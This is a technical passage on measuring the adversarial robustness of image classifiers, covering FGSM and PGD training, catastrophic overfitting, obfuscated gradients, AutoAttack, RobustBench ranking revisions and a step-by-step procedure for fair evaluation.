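| Single-step | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, with three fixed networks | 56.7% | 66.6% |

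The ensemble-trained network scores 17 points lower than the other network on single-step attacks, but 7 points higher on transfer attacks, which ensemble training was designed to resist. Neither network withstands iterative white-box attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist transfer attacks, because the attacks that succeeded against it seemed to transfer poorly. They perturbed images using one ImageNet network, kept those it misclassified, and counted how many another network also misclassified. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for untargeted iterative attacks, and 9% to 15% for iterative attacks on the least likely class. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the network used to compute them.

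These rates make FGSM's advantage look larger than it is, because they leave out the images on which FGSM failed to fool the first network. When Kurakin and colleagues counted errors on all the attacked images, the error rates on the other networks were 45% to 55% for FGSM and 40% to 51% for the untargeted iterative attack.

Single-step examples transferred best in the ImageNet tests, but they aren't generally the better choice for a transfer attack. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM perturbations from a wide network with ordinary training reduced a smaller network's accuracy to 27.6%, while perturbations from seven steps of PGD reduced it to 1.4%.

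### FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues also give the most complete table of the effects of FGSM training at a budget of 8/255. The randomised column uses Tramèr and colleagues' attack.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | Randomised FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
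| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

For both architectures, the FGSM-trained network has the highest accuracy under FGSM, by about 39 points, and the lowest under PGD, below even the network with no adversarial training. Its accuracy under FGSM is higher than its clean accuracy, which could not happen if FGSM found the worst-case perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same result on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to FGSM's very restricted set of perturbations.

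Randomised FGSM, which had revealed the ImageNet network's weakness, barely changed the scores here. Evidently, either the misleading slopes extended further from the images or the network had also learned to handle FGSM perturbations from nearby points. A transfer attack revealed the problem. The FGSM-trained wide network was 95.1% accurate under its own FGSM attack, but only 53.7% accurate under FGSM perturbations from an ordinary wide network.

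### Catastrophic overfitting

Those results describe finished networks. During FGSM training, a network often becomes moderately robust, then loses all its robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the data). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They wanted to make FGSM training work because it takes only about twice the computation of ordinary training, and they found that its success depended on small changes to the attack. They tested every CIFAR-10 network below with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

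| Training attack | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The fourth network took 12 minutes to train and the PGD-trained one 69.

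Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked the collapse during training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD on this network. An evaluator using only FGSM would have measured robustness roughly correctly for 22 epochs, then mistaken the collapse for a doubling of robustness.

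Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps by giving the network a greater variety of perturbations. They tested it by forcing every PGD training perturbation to change each pixel by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$, as FGSM does. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety wasn't the deciding factor.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbations shorter. Take a pixel whose change starts anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, moves up by $\alpha$, and stops at $\varepsilon$ if it gets there. Averaging over the starting points gives

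$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left(\int_{-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon-\alpha} (\eta+\alpha)^2\, d\eta + \alpha\varepsilon^2\right) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and a step of $10/255$, the root mean square change is about 7.1/255. Curvature affects a shorter perturbation less, so the single step stays accurate for longer. If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 should work equally well. With early stopping, it did about as well, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60% for the random start. The full 8/255 step reached 36.35%. The explanation also fits the collapse with a step of $2\varepsilon$ in Wong and colleagues' table, because that step carries every pixel to the edge of the budget from any starting point.

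The random start only postpones the problem. It raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore attack the curvature directly. Their method, GradAlign, rewards the network during training for a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

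where $\eta$ is a random point within the budget. The value is 1 if the loss is linear over the allowed region and near zero if gradients at neighbouring points are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the networks collapsed.

According to *SORA*, later remedies add more random noise without clipping it (N-FGSM), adapt the step size for each image, or skip pixels with negligible gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares many of them under AutoAttack at 8/255. The results below are averages with standard deviations across training runs.

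| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

Plain FGSM training doesn't score zero here because the protocol keeps the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Selecting by FGSM accuracy would have picked a version from after the collapse. Weight averaging alone adds six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the single-step methods' lead over plain PGD isn't evidence that a weaker training attack is better.

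### What causes the collapse

Recent work offers several explanations, which may be compatible. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few abnormal adversarial examples appear before the collapse. On these images the attack lowers the loss, as in the one-pixel example at the start, where FGSM raised the margin from 1 to 2.3. Penalising these examples during training prevented the collapse, which is evidence that they help cause it but doesn't explain why the first ones appear.

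*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features it had used for several classes at once. This loss could equally be a cause or a consequence of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger, much as it does in label leaking.

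Pan saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the drop took 75 batches. The only early sign was a fall in the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches.

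He then compared the network's weights with their running average, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. To fix this, he resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points.

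The flat path was measured directly and fits the degenerate-minimum argument well, since both solutions give a low training loss. The claim that the weights wander there under random noise is weaker. Pan's three FGSM runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which looks more like a steady push, and he accepts that the drift in plain FGSM training is biased. The remedy was also tested in only a few runs. None of the four guarded CIFAR-10 runs ended in collapse, but Pan notes that this is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

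An iterative attack can also overstate the robustness of such networks. In his measurements, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Three steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel from its original value to the edge of an 8/255 budget, so this is a weak version of PGD, but it was as misleading as FGSM.

### Masking that defeats iterative attacks

More steps don't always help. In the one-pixel example, PGD starts from the original image at $d = 0$ and takes steps of a quarter of the budget. The first step goes to $d = -0.075$, where the slope makes the next step return to 0, so PGD alternates between these two points forever. PGD succeeds from any random start above $d = 0.02$.

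Some defences mislead every attack that relies on the network's gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied these in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and distinguished three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations with no useful derivative. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and substitute the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass.
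- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that alter the image or network at random on each use. One gradient describes only one random draw, so the attacker averages over many.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** often come from very long computations. Fifty stages that each halve the slope shrink it by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Defensive distillation shrinks gradients too, by inflating the logits.

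*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, under the threat models from the defences' own papers. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients.

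The warning signs of a false score are results that a competent attack couldn't produce. Single-step attacks shouldn't beat iterative ones, but the randomised step did on ImageNet. Transfer attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, and random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Success should also rise with the budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, but Kurakin and colleagues' trained network was slightly more accurate at $\varepsilon = 16$ than at $\varepsilon = 2$.

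A network can pass some of these tests and still have masked gradients. In one of Pan's runs without a reset, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images after the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

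## Why a change of attack reorders networks

For a fixed norm, budget and set of test images, each network has one true robust accuracy. If two attacks rank the same networks differently under these conditions, at least one attack must have missed adversarial examples. This happened with Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which swapped ranks between a single-step attack and an untargeted iterative one. But two evaluations can also disagree because they measure different things, such as robustness at different budgets, and then both rankings may be correct.

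### Attacks that fall short by different amounts

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they used it to re-evaluate published defences and also reported the accuracy under each of its four attacks. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack is never higher than accuracy under any one of them. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack with accuracy under a single run of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The reported accuracy comes from the paper that proposed each defence.

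| Network | Clean | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and co-authors | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Wang | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Pang and co-authors | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

Cross-entropy Auto-PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.71 points on Mądry and colleagues' network and by 89.48 points on Pang and colleagues' network. If networks were ranked by this attack alone, the one in the last row would come first among the 25 that Croce and Hein tested at this budget, although AutoAttack fooled it on every image.

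In the full re-evaluation of 49 deterministic networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. Accuracy also fell in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

The original figures came from different tests, since each paper used its own attack and some used only a subset of the test images. The re-evaluation therefore corrected, among other things, for differences in effort between the papers' attacks.

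### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. The usual version is Spearman's. For $n$ networks without ties, let $d_i$ be the difference between network $i$'s places in the two rankings. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, $-1$ for opposite ones, and near zero for unrelated ones. If the top two of five networks swap places, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

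The coefficient weighs every part of the list equally, so it can hide changes that matter. Reversing the order of the top three networks in a list of ten still gives a coefficient of 0.95.

For the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the rank correlation between the reported accuracies and those under AutoAttack is only 0.38. Of the 300 pairs of networks, 96 changed order. Zhang and Xu's network fell from first place to 17th, and Wang and Zhang's fell from second to 22nd as its accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%. Carmon and co-authors' network rose from third to first. Seven networks with higher reported accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network ranked below it under AutoAttack.

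Nine of the 25 lost more than 10 points, so the original attacks on them had plainly not converged. Among the other 16, the rank correlation is 0.96 and only 9 of 120 pairs changed order. (Leaving out the networks that moved most was bound to raise the correlation, but it does show where nearly all the disorder came from.)

The 16 networks that held up are the serious contenders, and a few of them changed places. Rice and co-authors had reported a robust accuracy of 58%, Hendrycks and co-authors 57.4%, and Alayrac and co-authors 56.30%. AutoAttack gave 53.42%, 54.92% and 56.03%, which reverses the order. The original evaluation was too high by at least 0.27 points for Alayrac and co-authors' network and by at least 4.58 for Rice and co-authors'. These errors have the same cause as those for the broken defences, but they are only a few points in size.

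No future attack can change which network ranks first among the nine tested with AutoAttack on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A network by Zhang and co-authors came first with 93.96% robust accuracy, and a verifier had already certified at least 93.32% for it. No other network scored above 92.83%, and a stronger attack could only lower that score.

### Equal ε, unequal perturbations

Two attacks can use the same $\varepsilon$ and still make changes of very different size. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them adversarially. They used three attacks, each of which takes one step from the original image and differs from the others only in how it scales the gradient $g$:

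$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

The first is FGSM and the second is the usual L2 step. The third, which they call the L-infinity attack, divides the gradient by its largest entry. Only the pixel with the largest derivative then moves by the full $\varepsilon$. A pixel with a derivative a tenth as large moves by $\varepsilon/10$, whereas FGSM would move both by $\varepsilon$.

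At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the undefended networks' accuracy fell by 0.232 under FGSM, from 0.893 to 0.661, but by only 0.055 under the third attack. Both perturbations stay within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so the networks' robust accuracy at that budget is at most 0.661. The third attack lowers accuracy less because it leaves most of the budget unused. In the linear approximation, it raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2^2/\|g\|_\infty$, which is never more than FGSM's $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

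Ismalej and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations after clipping, which makes it possible to find a fairer match:

| Attack | Largest pixel change | L2 length | Accuracy lost, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.232 |
| Gradient over its largest entry, 8/255 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 0.055 |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.039 |

The perturbations in the last two rows have almost the same L2 length. At that length the rescaled gradient does slightly more damage than FGSM, as expected, because the gradient is the best direction for an L2 step. FGSM at 4/255 caused a drop of 0.087, so the third attack at a nominal 8/255 was about as harmful as FGSM between 2/255 and 4/255.

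The mismatch reorders the defended networks too. These are the accuracies at the largest budget, which was 32/255 for FGSM and the third attack and 2 for the L2 step:

| Attack used in training | Tested on the same attack | FGSM | L2 step | Gradient over its largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.756 |
| L2 step | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.758 |
| Gradient over its largest entry | 0.741 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.741 |

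When each network is tested with the attack used to train it, the networks in the bottom row lead by about 21 points because their test is easier. They come last under each of the three attacks applied to all the networks, though the gap under the weakest attack is within the variation between training runs.

This also explains most of the paper's main finding, that accuracy ranks the defences in the opposite order to measures of how far an attack shifts a network's internal representations. The rankings are opposed when each network faces the attack used in its own training, but they agree when every network faces FGSM. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that a common attack makes the rankings agree, and they acknowledge that they matched $\varepsilon$ but not the perturbations actually applied.

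All three attacks take a single step, so every accuracy here could be a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The figures for the FGSM-trained networks are the most doubtful, because FGSM training often masks gradients. Those networks' clean accuracy had also dropped to 0.859. Under an iterative attack, the L2-trained networks might well be more accurate than the FGSM-trained ones.

Budgets in different norms are even harder to match. On MNIST, Yao and colleagues paired an L-infinity budget of 0.1 with an L2 budget of 2.8, which also allows an attacker to turn seven pixels from black to white.

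### Curves that cross

Even perfect attacks can produce different rankings if they report different parts of the robustness–perturbation curve. Suppose two networks classify the same five images correctly, with these invented minimum distortions in units of 1/255:

- Network A: 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12
- Network B: 2, 3, 7, 15 and 20

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 100% | 60% |
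| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 10/255 | 20% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 16/255 | 0% | 20% |
| Median minimum distortion | 9 | 7 |
| Mean minimum distortion | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The curves meet at 9/255, and B has the higher accuracy from 10/255 until its curve reaches zero at 20/255. Accuracy at one $\varepsilon$ is the height of the curve at that point, while the mean distortion is the area under the whole curve. B's area is larger because of its last two images.

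An evaluator who ran PGD at 8/255 would therefore prefer A, while one who ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and reported the average distortion would prefer B, even if both attacks worked correctly.

If A's curve were never below B's, A would do at least as well on every measure in the table. So if exact measurements show that one network has higher accuracy and the other has higher mean distortion, their curves must cross. This inference is less certain with real attacks, because each point on a measured curve is only an upper bound on the true accuracy.

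Networks probably often change rank when the attack changes. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with ordinary training were more accurate than PGD-trained ones on clean images but far less accurate under PGD at 8/255.

Leading defences can also change order as the attack budget grows. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a best known robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. MixedNUTS, in sixth place, had 95.19% and 69.71%. If these figures are close to the true values, MixedNUTS is the more accurate network up to some budget below 8/255.

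### A ranking of 326 classifiers

Several of these causes appear together in a study by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Accuracy*, which rated 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. The main protocol for robustness was mild. They ran FGSM and ten steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, divided each accuracy by the clean accuracy $A$, and took the geometric mean:

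$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}}$$

Under this formula, resisting the weaker attack raises a network's score. If a network still correctly classifies 36% of the originally correct images under FGSM and 4% under PGD, it scores 0.12, three times its score under PGD alone. Dividing by clean accuracy can also change the order. If robust accuracy is the same under both attacks, a network with 80% clean and 48% robust accuracy scores 0.60, which ranks it below a network with 60% clean and 42% robust accuracy, which scores 0.70.

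In an appendix, Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurement with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the original and AutoAttack scores was 0.64, which they call fairly high. If the two scores were jointly normal, the two attacks would rank about 27% of network pairs in opposite orders. The mean score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 with AutoAttack, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

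They argue that AutoAttack is too strong for their purposes because it reduces the scores of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 0.1. Their overall ranking measures each quality in standard deviations from the average network and takes a weighted mean, with adversarial robustness given a weight of one-eighteenth. Robustness scores under AutoAttack have a standard deviation of only 0.03, so an adversarially trained network that scores 0.74 is about 23 standard deviations above average. This contributes roughly 1.3 to the network's overall score of 1.39, so the other eight qualities hardly matter. All of the top five networks in the AutoAttack ranking were adversarially trained, compared with none of the top five under the milder protocol.

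This is a fair objection to that way of combining scores, and Hesse and colleagues note that different weights would solve the problem. But their comparison of training methods shows why the objection isn't a reason to trust the milder scores as measurements of robustness.

| Networks | Milder protocol | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3 recipe, 100 epochs | 0.32 | 0.05 |
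| A2 recipe, 300 epochs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A1 recipe, 600 epochs | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1, A2 and A3 recipes combine modern training techniques without using adversarial examples. (The first four rows average 19 networks each and the last row 11, so the groups aren't matched.) Under the milder protocol, A1 training looks almost as good as adversarial training, and robustness seems to increase with training time. Hesse and colleagues suggest that longer training moves the decision boundaries further from the images. But AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 95% of the images that the A1 networks had classified correctly, and the extra epochs showed no benefit against it.

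Much of the variation that disappeared under AutoAttack therefore reflected how badly FGSM and PGD had failed. One possible reason for these failures is that the A recipes train with a multi-label objective, which may leave the softmax cross-entropy with poor gradients, though the paper doesn't test this.

Two other improvements disappeared under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning after self-supervised training, which needs no labels, had raised the milder score from 0.16 to 0.24, but the AutoAttack score was 0.07 with or without it. Semi-supervised training, which uses both labelled and unlabelled images, had raised the milder score from 0.13 to 0.20, but the AutoAttack score was 0.04 in both cases. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge these two exceptions. The top five networks in their original ranking all used one of the two methods.

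If a strong attack reduces nearly every network's accuracy to zero, the natural response is to lower the perturbation budget until their accuracy curves separate. Using a weaker attack also spreads the scores out, but the differences then partly reflect how much each network interferes with the attack's search for adversarial examples.

A second problem with the comparison is that the attacks almost certainly used different budgets. The score for adversarially trained networks rose from 0.52 to 0.68 when the supposedly stronger AutoAttack replaced the weaker attacks, but at the same budget AutoAttack should leave accuracy no higher than ten steps of PGD would. AutoAttack may have run at 4/255, the usual choice on ImageNet. The printed PGD formula also takes ten steps of the full 8/255 without projecting back into the budget, which would let a pixel move by 80/255 if the code did the same.

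The 0.64 therefore reflects a change of attack and probably a change of budget. If AutoAttack had the smaller budget, the fall from 0.2 to 0.04 understates how much the milder attacks overestimated accuracy at 8/255.

### Revisions to RobustBench

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy by different amounts on different networks. RobustBench therefore invites attacks designed for a particular defence and lists the best known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's. On the CIFAR-10 list of April 2026, the best known figure was lower for 16 of the 98 defended networks. For 11 of these, the difference was at most 0.13 points and came from a more thorough evaluation by the original authors. The other five differed by 0.37, 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points.

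Three of those five are existing networks from the list with a new component added. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has another case. The table gives the best known accuracy of each original network and the two figures for the version with the component.

| Added component and dataset | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
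| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the component seems to improve robustness when measured with AutoAttack but reduce it when measured with a more suitable attack. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Its lower figures came from Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for that operation's derivative. For the Stable Neural ODE, the lower figure came from adding Auto-PGD examples transferred from the original network, which suggests masked gradients.

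Researchers have tailored attacks to the modified networks but may not have given the original ones equal attention, so the small losses in the second and fourth rows are less certain than the disappearance of the gains. The ranking clearly changes either way. The Stable Neural ODE would have been fifth on the CIFAR-10 list by AutoAttack alone but was 16th by the best known figures, and MeanSparse dropped from first to second on both lists.

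A WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images ranked first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The CIFAR-100 leader had 42.66%. The network that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in late 2020, with 65.87%, was 13th by April 2026.

Further down the list, tiny revisions can change the order. The networks in 22nd and 23rd place had best known accuracies of 62.79% and 62.76%, but AutoAttack alone gave 62.79% and 62.80%, which would have reversed their order. These gaps amount to three images and one image out of the 10,000 in the test set. If the two networks differed in whether they withstood the attack on 5% of the images, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.22 points from the choice of test images alone, several times larger than either gap.

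## How to run a fair evaluation

A fair comparison tests every network on the same images, with the same budget, and with attacks strong enough to find most of its errors. The last condition is the hardest to meet because the most effective attack varies from network to network. The evaluator therefore starts with attacks that need little computation, adds others that fail for different reasons, and finishes with one designed for the defence being tested.

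### Fixing the claim

The evaluator first writes down a threat model, which specifies the norm, the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

The threat model applies to the attacker as well as the defender. If a paper claims that its defence withstands L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack that changes every MNIST pixel by 0.1 doesn't refute the claim, because the perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.8. The result may still be worth publishing.

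Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defence may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and querying the network doesn't reveal it. For example, the defence may keep secret the fresh random numbers it draws for each prediction, but not a fixed random vector it adds to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

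### The attacks in order

1. Run FGSM on every image. A low accuracy already refutes a claim of robustness, but a high one settles nothing.
2. Run PGD from several random starts, then increase the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Replace cross-entropy with a loss built from the logits, and aim at several wrong classes in turn.
4. Add a minimum-distortion attack, which approaches the decision boundary differently and also gives the rest of the robustness–perturbation curve.
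5. Add a gradient-free attack, in case the gradients are misleading.
6. Study the defence and write an attack for it.
7. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

For step 2, Doldo and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 steps. Most images needed far fewer, but a few on defended networks needed thousands. They also report that fixed-step PGD usually comes within one point of RobustBench's ensemble on ImageNet, so the later steps often change little on conventional networks.

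Accuracy can also stop falling when a different attack could still lower it. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum at seven step sizes on four adversarially trained networks. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value Auto-PGD reached. A plateau means that running the same attack for longer would find little more, so the next attack should differ in type as well as number of iterations.

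Step 3 can make a large difference. Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD with a version aimed at nine classes on 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using the logit-ratio loss for both. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy on 35 networks, by more than 11 points on three of them. Part of this difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted version had five. On MNIST, the untargeted version did better on six of nine networks, so it is worth running both.

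A defence by Xiao and co-authors shows why step 5 is needed. It replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the network's scores jump and the gradient nearly useless. The network's accuracy was 79.28% both on clean images and under FAB, the minimum-distortion attack. Two forms of Auto-PGD reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

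### Counting image by image

Suppose two attacks run on the same 100 images, all of which the network classifies correctly. The first breaks 50 and the second breaks 48, including 38 that the first also breaks. Together they break $50 + 48 - 38 = 60$, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Taking the lower of the two separate accuracies would give 50%, even though the evaluator has adversarial examples for 60 of the images.

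In general, if $B_a$ is the set of images that attack $a$ breaks, counting any image the network already gets wrong, then for $n$ images

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{|B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots|}{n} \;\le\; \min_a \Big(1 - \frac{|B_a|}{n}\Big)$$

To count the images that at least one attack breaks, the evaluator has to save each attack's result for each image. The separate totals aren't enough, because two attacks that break 50 and 48 images could together break anywhere from 50 to 98.

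The gain from combining attacks is usually smaller than in this example. On the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, accuracy under the combined attacks was 0 to 2.17 points lower than under the best single attack. For the 15 most robust networks, the difference was at most 0.30 points.

To save time, an evaluator can run each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks. The final count stays the same, but the evaluator no longer gets the model's accuracy under each attack separately, which some of the checks below require. To get those accuracies, the evaluator can also run every attack on the same few hundred images.

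A randomised network needs a different rule because it can misclassify an image by chance. If it does so on 10% of passes whatever the attacker does, at least one of four attacks with one try each will appear to succeed 34% of the time. Croce and Hein therefore ran each attack five times and, for each image, kept the attack with the best average result.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack automates steps 2 to 5 and the image-by-image count. Its settings are fixed, so the user has nothing to tune. For each component, the last column of the table shows the largest gap on any network between accuracy under that component and accuracy under the best single attack.

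| Component | Setting | What it catches | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Untargeted, one run of 100 steps | Errors in randomised networks | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted logit-ratio loss | Nine classes, 100 steps each | Errors that a vanishing cross-entropy gradient hides | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Nine classes, 100 steps each | Errors close to the image, including some that Auto-PGD misses | 59 points |
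| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | Errors that gradients don't lead to | 70 points |

The second component was the most reliable and usually gave the lowest accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet. Square Attack was the best or joint best on all nine MNIST networks, and FAB was the best on five of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity. Cross-entropy Auto-PGD was never the best on any of the 46 deterministic networks in the paper's main results. It is still worth including for randomised defences, where it beat the logit-ratio version in all nine tests.

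Randomised defences also require changes to the suite. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left FAB out of the combined score because it stops on or just beside the decision boundary, where a small random change in the network can undo the error.

"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" recommends AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, but doesn't claim it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack tries only a small share of ImageNet's wrong classes and isn't designed around any particular defence. These limits made the later corrections on RobustBench possible.

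### What a cheaper version costs

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, had only one graphics card, so he dropped FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. He reports that the accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench. For example, the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 74.1% instead of 73.71%.

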